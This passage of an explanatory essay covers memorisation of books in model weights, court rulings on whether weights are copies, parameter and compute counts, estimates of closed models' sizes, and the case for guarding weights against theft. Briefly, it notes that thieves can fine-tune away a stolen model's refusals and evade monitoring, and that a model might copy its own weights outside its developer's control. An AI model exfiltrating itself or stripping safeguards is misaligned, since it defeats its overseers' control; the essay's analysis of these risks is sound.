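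The same study compared four books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors, which the model couldn't have memorised. A passage counted as memorised only if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage in the same author's newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

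Much of this text would never appear in practice. The study used probability thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, users could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Memorisation and extraction therefore need to be measured separately.

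Lawyers now cite such figures in lawsuits, so it matters how they are measured. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this total counts matches as short as five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases. In a control run with a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories, the same measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts that the study's long matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted large parts of some copyrighted books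 from commercial models despite their safeguards, although most attempts yielded little.

### Two courts, two answers

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each had to decide whether a model's weights contained copies of copyrighted works. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics by nine well-known German writers and could reproduce them. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific pieces of training data.

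The Munich Regional Court sided mostly with GEMA on 11 November. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and held that this was enough for a reproduction under copyright law. The court did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The models had output the lyrics without deceptive prompting, so the court had direct evidence that the models contained them.

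OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing training data but not to the training itself. A song that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The law firm MME (2026) expects that the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice.

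The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, and the photographs of the agency Getty Images. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs, having accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. That left the narrower claim that Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model itself.

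On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features. In her view, even if works were copied during training, that did not make the resulting model a copy.

In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, accepting that it had "a real prospect of success" (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it doesn't contain a copy, according to Tobitt (2025), a journalist at Press Gazette. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

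The rulings conflict less than their wording suggests. The Munich case involved lyrics that the models could reproduce, while the London court based its decision on the finding that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* says the London decision has practical effect only for models that don't store copies of the works in question. A British court considering a model like Llama 3.1 70B and a book like Harry Potter would face different facts.

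### Weights as a compressed file

A compressed text file is a copy of the text because a program can restore the text from it. Nobody can read the file until a program unpacks it, and it may contain no complete sentence because repeated phrases can be replaced with references to a pattern.

This comparison shows a weakness in the London court's reasoning. Weights are the product of patterns, but so are the contents of a compressed file, so that fact alone can't show that a work is absent. The finding that the photographs were not in the model is a stronger basis for the decision. If nobody can recover a photograph from the weights by any means, the weights are more like notes about photography than an archive. The comparison doesn't help Getty's argument on appeal either, because that argument depends on how the model was made, not on what it contains.

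The Munich reasoning fits the comparison better, because the court looked at whether the lyrics came back out and not at how they were stored, much as it might treat an archive in an unfamiliar format. But unpacking an archive restores every file exactly and without hints, whereas a model needs a prompt and reproduces only a few works, sometimes with mistakes. It therefore matters how much of the text the prompt supplies. If the prompt already contains the lyrics, the output is no evidence that the weights store them. In the Harry Potter experiment, a few opening tokens were enough to produce the whole novel, so nearly all the text must have come from the weights.

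Many passages fall between these extremes. Reconstructing a passage to which the model gives a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 70 more bits of information, to pick it out from everything else the model might write. The weights hold part of such a passage, and only someone who already has the text can supply the rest. Neither court had to decide how complete a stored work must be before it counts as a copy.

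The answer also differs from work to work, so Cooper and colleagues conclude in their 2025 study that class actions, in which one case covers all authors, are poorly suited to these claims. They add that if a court held that Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of Harry Potter and that no exception applies, every download of the published weights might count as distributing the book. American courts have not settled whether weights are copies. Taylor Wessing notes that the judge in Kadrey's case against Meta did not analyse the question.

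### Personal data in weights

European data protection law raises a similar question about whether models contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told regulators to judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model is not anonymous, data protection law applies to it, and unlawful training can affect whether later use is lawful.

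This test is broader than copyright in one respect, because data protection covers information about a person in any wording, while copyright protects a work's expression. If the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies were real, the models would hold their birth dates and employers as personal data without having kept any of the sentences.

The test is less strict in another respect, because it emphasizes reasonable means. A detail that takes 3 × 10²¹ attempts to obtain would hardly count, but one that appears in reply to a simple question would. The result also depends on access, since someone who downloads a model can query it without limit and examine its internal values. The same weights could therefore count as anonymous inside a company but not after the company publishes them.

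## Parameter counts as a measure of size

A model with more parameters can store more, and until about 2022 people treated the parameter count as shorthand for how good a model was. Developers still put the count in a model's name, and some laws mention it. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, has two counts, the total and a much smaller number of active parameters.

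### Counting one layer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a short formula for the standard design. If each token's list has d numbers, the attention part has four matrices of d × d weights and the feed-forward part has two of d × 4d. That makes

weights per layer = 4d² + 8d² = 12d²

The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Each layer has 12 × 1,600² = 30.7 million weights, so all 48 have 1.47 billion. The embedding table, which GPT-2 also uses as its output matrix, adds 50,257 × 1,600 = 80 million, for a total of about 1.56 billion.

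Newer designs depart slightly from the formula. For each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the formula gives 201 million weights, but the actual number is 218 million. The feed-forward matrices are wider than the standard ones, which adds more weights than the model saves by making two of the attention matrices smaller.

A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward part much more. The layer has many alternative sets of feed-forward matrices, the experts, and a small extra matrix (the router) scores them and picks a few for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes 60 such layers. Each has 384 experts, of which the router picks 8, plus one more that every token uses. An expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights:

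- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million
- all experts: 385 × 44.0 million × 60 layers = 1,017 billion
- experts used for one token: 9 × 44.0 million × 60 layers = 23.8 billion

Attention and the other parts that every token uses add about 9 billion. The active count is therefore 32.6 billion and the total just over a trillion. (Moonshot gives 1.04 trillion, though these dimensions add up to about 1.03.)

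Labels such as "8B" give the total number of parameters, rounded to a convenient number of billions. Moonshot rounds even more freely, describing a model with 2.8 trillion parameters as "3T-class". For mixtures of experts, many developers now give both total and active parameter counts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of fully open models, unrelated to Kimi K2, that includes 36B-A4B, which has 36 billion parameters in total and 4 to 5 billion active. An older style of label, used for Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, is misleading because it suggests 8 × 22 = 176 billion parameters. The model has only 141 billion because its eight experts share the same attention weights.

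### Memory, running cost and training compute

The memory a model needs depends on its total parameter count, because the next token may need any of the experts and operators normally keep all of them loaded. The computation needed to process a token depends mainly on the active parameter count. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters does about 2N operations per token.

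During training, the backward pass that computes the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N per token. Over D tokens, that gives the usual estimate of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The dense K2-Horizon model uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token and trained on 22 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 32 billion × 22 trillion = 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

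| | K2-Horizon 32B | K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 36 billion | 1,040 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | about 4.5 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Memory for weights at 16 bits | 64 GB | 72 GB | 2,080 GB |
| Operations per token | 64 billion | 9 billion | 65 billion |
| Training tokens | 22 trillion | 22 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

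Kimi K2 has more than 30 times as many parameters as the dense model, yet it took less compute to train. Using its total parameter count in the formula by mistake would give 9.7 × 10²⁵, about 32 times the correct figure.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this work because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long, but it matters a great deal for long documents. Moonshot's engineers calculated that doubling Kimi K2's attention heads, the units that make these comparisons, would raise the computation by 83% for a text of 128,000 tokens. The change would add less than 1% to the total parameter count.

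### How the count lost its place as a measure of ability

Kaplan and colleagues gave researchers good reason to care about size. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Each doubling of N reduces the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a GPT-2 model with 48 narrower layers.

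"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Labs followed this advice, or at least built models that fit it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and by early 2022 DeepMind had described Gopher, with 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia a model with 530 billion. Developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

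In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that large language models such as Gopher were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

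Part of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table because the curves looked cleaner without it, while the DeepMind group included it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to this choice, together with the small size of the models in the earlier study. Vocabulary matrices like this one make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. Among the models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's method leaves out 93.5% of the parameters in the smallest, which has 5 million, and 8% in one with 902 million. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. The second paper also attributes part of the gap to how the earlier team set its learning rates and other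 training options.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer uses less compute each time it runs, so developers have gone far past the ratio. The dense K2-Horizon model trained on nearly 700 tokens per parameter, and Apertus 8B on about 1,900.

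Small models then began to beat much larger old ones. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* relays two examples from the AI researcher Sara Hooker: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B trained on more tokens than Falcon, about 15 trillion compared with 3.5 trillion, but by the formula it still took only about a fifth of the compute. Better data and training methods must therefore account for much of the difference between those two models.

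The parameter count is still a decent guide to how many facts a model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Among mixtures of experts, the total count explained 67% of the variation in scores and the active count only 41%, which makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts.

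The study also compared models of equal size released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models did no better than older ones on the study's own questions, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have therefore learned to get more reasoning, but apparently not more facts, out of the same number of parameters.

Total size affects more than factual knowledge, though. When the Kimi K2 team added more experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed, the loss kept falling. Choosing 8 experts from 64 took 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as choosing 8 from 384. But total size doesn't determine ability by itself, and neither does the active count. The dense *K2-Horizon* model has nearly the same total as 36B-A4B and seven times as many active parameters, yet the two score within a few points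 of each other on every benchmark. Neither count predicts ability well across different designs.

### The largest open-weight models

Moonshot AI's model card for its July 2026 release, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active because each layer's router picks only 16 of 896 experts. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, the largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, at 1.6 trillion parameters each. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives V4-Pro's active count as 49 billion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists the figures for the company's previous generation.

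| Model | Total | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, shares a row with K3 because it is the same model after more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Its score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2% without an increase in size.

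### Closed models and outside estimates

OpenAI published GPT-3's size, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. Two months later, Google introduced PaLM 2 and disclosed only that the largest version was significantly smaller than the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM and took more compute to train. The leading American labs have mostly kept the sizes of their main models secret since then.

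Nikolić (2026) suggests in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that labs have a commercial motive for withholding parameter counts, since anyone who knew a model's size could estimate what it costs to run and compare that with its price. The commercial reasons seem stronger than the safety ones, because a count alone gives little help to someone who wants to build a dangerous model.

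Outsiders can estimate a model's parameter count from the speed and price of the service that runs it, since larger models need more hardware for each token. The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because outsiders don't know what chips the company uses, how it groups requests or what profit it makes.

Nikolić instead estimates a model's size from how well it has memorised famous texts. The model predicts the next word after short fragments from 37 works, including *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and Nikolić compares its accuracy with that of 19 dense open-weight models of known size. When Nikolić held out each of these 19 in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For closed models, which may be mixtures of experts, the study reports only lower bounds, and these can be very loose. Its lower bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro is 111 billion parameters,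 but the model has a trillion.

Nikolić reports that the bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in a test, but one bound probably failed. The study lists WizardLM-2 8x22B, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral, at 176 billion parameters and gives it a lower bound of 151 billion. The actual total is 141 billion, so the bound appeared to hold only because the listed total was too high.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates size from the number of obscure facts a model knows. The two methods give very different pictures of the same closed models:

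| Model | Nikolić: at least | *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*: best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2–2.5 trillion |

A lower bound of 111 billion is compatible with 2.2 trillion, but the methods rank the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 looks much larger than GPT-4.1 by Nikolić's measure, but smaller when judged by the factual questions.

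The estimates from factual questions are also fragile. The first version of the study put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the study's code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised small models' scores and distorted the comparison. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which the two researchers didn't trust either. Bojie Li, who wrote the original study, tried other reasonable scoring choices, got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion. The two researchers did confirm that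 newer models don't know more facts than older models of the same size.

How often a model declines to answer can also distort the result. The revised study estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer more often, so its estimate is only a lower bound.

Estimates of parameter counts based on partial disclosures can be wrong. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the newsletter article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true number. The estimate equals 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so it probably came from the published share of experts in use. That calculation omits attention and the other parameters that every token uses.

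### Counts and compute in regulation

Regulators can require developers to disclose a model's size, but they still have to decide whether size is the right thing to regulate. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size, as one with at least "tens of billions of parameters". But its interim threshold for which models companies had to report was based on training compute, and was set at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

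The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both parameter counts and training compute. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. In the binding articles, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The European Commission can also consider the number of parameters, among other criteria, when it decides whether a model below that threshold poses systemic risk.

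In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission replaced the billion-parameter test with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models that generate text, speech, images or video. It described this as roughly the compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula, a model of that size would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

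Compute suits this purpose because it reflects both a model's size and how long it trained, so a small model can still cross a threshold if its training run is very long. Developers have to budget for compute in advance, so they know before training starts whether they are likely to cross a threshold. Using compute also avoids arguments about total and active parameters. A model with Kimi K2's active parameter count reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 51 trillion tokens, and one with Kimi K3's reaches it after 16 trillion.

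As a measure of ability, compute has some of the same weaknesses as size. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B with fewer parameters and less compute. Moonshot AI says K3's design has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2's, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as methods improve. Training after the main run also complicates the measure, since it made K3.1 Pro more capable. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total, so a developer can take a model over the threshold without adding parameters.

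## The argument for guarding weights

A developer can spend more than 10²⁵ operations on training a model and end up with files that fit on one hard drive. The usual argument for keeping those files secret has five premises:

1. Weights are very costly to make.
2. They are cheap to copy.
3. A copy is nearly all that anyone needs to use the model.
4. Whoever holds a copy escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and can retrain the model.
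5. Nobody can recall a copy.

The conclusion is that developers should keep the weights on computers they control and let outsiders use the model only through a service. RAND, an American research organisation, makes this case at length in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. Those companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the premises false.

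The premises aren't enough by themselves, because they are also more or less true of an unreleased film, which a studio guards only to protect its income. Whether weights deserve more protection than a film depends on what someone could do with them.

### The cost of making and copying weights

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the cost of a training run from the energy it uses and the depreciation of the hardware. A 2024 study of 45 frontier models found that this cost was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. Growth since then seems to have been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses the institute's data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, so the cost has roughly doubled every year.

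Developers spend far more than this on the work around the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

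These larger figures overstate what a thief would save. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip the failed experiments and match a model for a fraction of the original cost. Stolen weights might save such a competitor hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a hard drive costing a few hundred dollars at most. Transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours.

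Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, finds some reassurance in the size of the files. An engineer can remember an algorithmic insight and pass it on in a sentence or two, but terabytes of weights have to leave through a cable or on a physical device, and a developer can limit how fast data flows out. Hardly anyone, even within the company, needs to read the weights directly, because using the model through a service is enough for most work. RAND gives similar reasons for concentrating on weights rather than on architecture, which many more employees need to know, or training data, much of which is public.

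### What a thief could run

A thief also needs the program that runs the model. RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture, although an unusual design could take months to reconstruct from the files alone. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick sketch of possible motives, Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's other secrets.

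Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3 can stand in for a large closed model, since Moonshot has published its size. At 4 bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 TB. A server with eight chips of 192 GB each has about 1.5 TB of memory, so the model barely fits, leaving little memory for the text it is processing. At 16 bits, the weights need 5.6 TB, or four such servers. Each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent them by the hour.

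Suppose a thief's servers produce 5,000 tokens a second in total and each AI agent needs 50. The thief can then keep 100 agents running day and night. That would be plenty for a criminal gang but far too little for a business with millions of customers.

Banerjee doubts that selling public access to a stolen model would be profitable, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The sales would also be easy to detect, since a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected.

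Scarce hardware therefore limits the commercial use of stolen weights much more than it limits private use by a government. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A state with a thousandth of that capacity could run at least 33,000 agents.

The obstacle largely disappears for small models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that American export controls on chips are partly meant to prevent the misuse of models that need high-performance hardware. These controls do little to prevent the misuse of a model that runs on a laptop.

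### Losing control of a copy

When someone misuses a model through a company's service, the company can block the request, examine the account's history, close the account and improve its filters the next day. None of these measures would affect a thief running the weights on private servers.

A thief who steals a model's weights also gets the refusals it learned in training, but can weaken them by fine-tuning. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes fine-tuning as relatively inexpensive once a model exists. Low-rank fine-tuning cuts the cost further, although the hardware must still hold the whole model in memory.

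A developer that discovers a theft can't undo it, because anyone with a copy can make more. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites news reports about Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

A stolen copy can also improve, because a thief with enough hardware could train it further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. So even if a developer correctly judges that a model is harmless when it leaks, that might no longer be true a year later.

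A company can't take back weights it has published, so it has a reason to wait when it doesn't know what a model can do. It can still publish the weights later. The case for waiting weakens as the company and outside testers learn more about the model, and in the meantime people who could have used the weights have to go without them.

### Different motives for secrecy

The simplest reason to guard weights is commercial. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter. Much of this income depends on customers being unable to get the same models elsewhere, so the company has a reason to guard any model that earns money, even if it is harmless.

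The same motive can leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. IFP, an American think tank, argues in an essay that a company bears only a fraction of the harm its security failures could cause. A company that invests heavily in security also falls behind competitors that don't. If so, companies will spend less on protecting weights than the public would want, even when their own interests favour secrecy.

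Criminals and terrorists would want a stolen model for its capabilities, which they could use without serving many customers. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, lists outcomes to avoid, starting with a terrorist using an unguarded model to create a bioweapon. But the gain from stealing a model depends on what people can already download. Rescorla argues that stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI isn't practical, because open models are already powerful enough for many purposes. On that view, guarding a model limits the harm such users can do only if the model has harmful capabilities that open models lack.

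Rival states have a wider range of uses for the weights. A government might want a model for its armed forces, surveillance or economy, or to speed up its own AI research. It might also buy the weights from another government. Banerjee imagines a price of $100 million or more, but doubts the weights would be worth that much while open-weight models are only a few months behind.

Some researchers also worry that a model could copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control.

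### How quickly stolen weights lose value

If competitors catch up within months, stolen weights give a thief only a few months' advantage. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, September 2026) reported that mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of flagship models at one-sixth of the cost. For ordinary commercial work, many buyers would lose little by choosing a mid-tier model.

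Companies with less computing power can find it harder to catch up. Epoch AI argues that ideas spreading from the leading labs probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a new model's innovations the day it was released might need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would use that time to move further ahead. Stealing the weights would avoid this delay, so those who would struggle most to catch up on their own have the most to gain from theft.

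A model's market value and danger also fall at different rates. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. The danger declines only as defences improve, for example when software companies fix the flaws that the model can find.

A government may also need only a few months. Suppose it steals a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and runs 33,000 agents for 90 days on hardware it already owns. That amounts to about 8,000 years of work by a single agent. If those agents break into another country's power grid or military networks, the access could remain useful long after the model is out of date. A three-month lead would be much less useful if the government had to spend it finding chips.

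### Secrecy and concentrated power

Keeping weights secret also protects the companies that already have the best models. These companies decide who may use their models, for what purposes and at what price, and they can withdraw access. Rescorla adds that anyone using a hosted model has to trust the provider not to misuse their data and to give appropriate answers.

The final say over a guarded model may rest with only a few people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Others in the field have also publicly raised concerns about dependence on closed models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* on an open letter about the importance of open-weight models.

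Secrecy may also keep the weights from academics and small companies without stopping a determined government from stealing them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), security reviews rated both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

Defenders of secrecy accept part of this. Brundage sees many benefits in open-source models and wants the strictest protection only for some systems. The IFP essay recommends developing the strongest security measures now, in case a model turns out to need them, but not applying all of them immediately. A company can also let outside researchers test a model thoroughly through a controlled service.

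Theft is unlikely to spread power more fairly, since a government that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep it to itself. But even if labs should guard their weights, there is still the question of who should control the guarded models. Better security makes that question more important because it removes one way the company could lose control.

### Three test cases

Almost nobody has a reason to steal a December 2024 frontier model, although it still satisfies all five premises. For example, it cost a great deal to train, and nobody could recall a stolen copy. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, whose weights are public, have in the past trailed the leaders by six months to a year, so a thief could download something better. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, and much the same is true of a model that public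 ones have overtaken. The developer might still withhold the old weights because they contain memorised books or personal data, but that legal worry has little to do with the premises.

The argument for guarding weights is much stronger for an unreleased frontier model. Outsiders can't download an equivalent, and they can't distil a model they can't query. For released models, distillation is a real alternative to stealing the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of using it. An unreleased model may also lack its final safety training, and the people who defend networks may not yet know what it can do.

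Even so, a thief might not make money from it. Banerjee expects the developer to respond to the thief's service by releasing its own best model and charging less. The case for guarding an unreleased model therefore rests mainly on misuse and the gains to rival states.

The third case is a model that mainly speeds up AI research. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is already to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Banerjee's hypothetical example is a model that makes research five times as fast. Suppose a country 12 months behind steals it as soon as the leader starts using it. The table measures progress in months of research at the old speed.

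| After three months | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the theft | 27 | 3 | 24 |
| With the theft | 27 | 15 | 12 |

The theft keeps the gap from doubling but doesn't close it, because the leader has the same model. Banerjee writes that such a theft would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. On these assumptions, though, the follower would also need another advantage, such as the leader slowing down for safety reasons. The table also assumes equal hardware, which favors the follower. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and a country without enough chips for the other work could not use the model's ideas as quickly.

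The objection that weights soon lose their value is weak here, because although the stolen model might be obsolete within a few months, the thief would keep the discoveries and any better models made with it. The objection about concentrated power is strongest here. If the weights stay secret, one company can do research five times as fast as everyone else, and its lead grows over universities, smaller companies and friendly governments as well as over potential thieves.

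## Copying a model's abilities without taking its weights

Even if a lab keeps its model's weights secure, a competitor can reproduce much of what the model can do. The competitor can train its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation, or learn the algorithmic insights used to build it.

| What the lab loses | What the taker gets | What it costs the taker | What the taker still lacks |
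|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model itself, ready to run and fine-tune | A break-in, then hardware to run the model | Most of the methods for building the next model |
| The behaviour | A different model that gives similar answers | Access to the original, and further training of an existing model | Abilities that the answers didn't show, and the original's safeguards |
| The know-how | Better or cheaper training for every later model | Sometimes only a conversation | The chips, data and engineers to use it |

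### Learning from a teacher's answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. A developer collects a large set of prompts, records the teacher's answers, and trains the student to predict those answers token by token. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, except that it covers only the tokens of the teacher's answers. The calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the developer only needs access to the teacher through an ordinary service.

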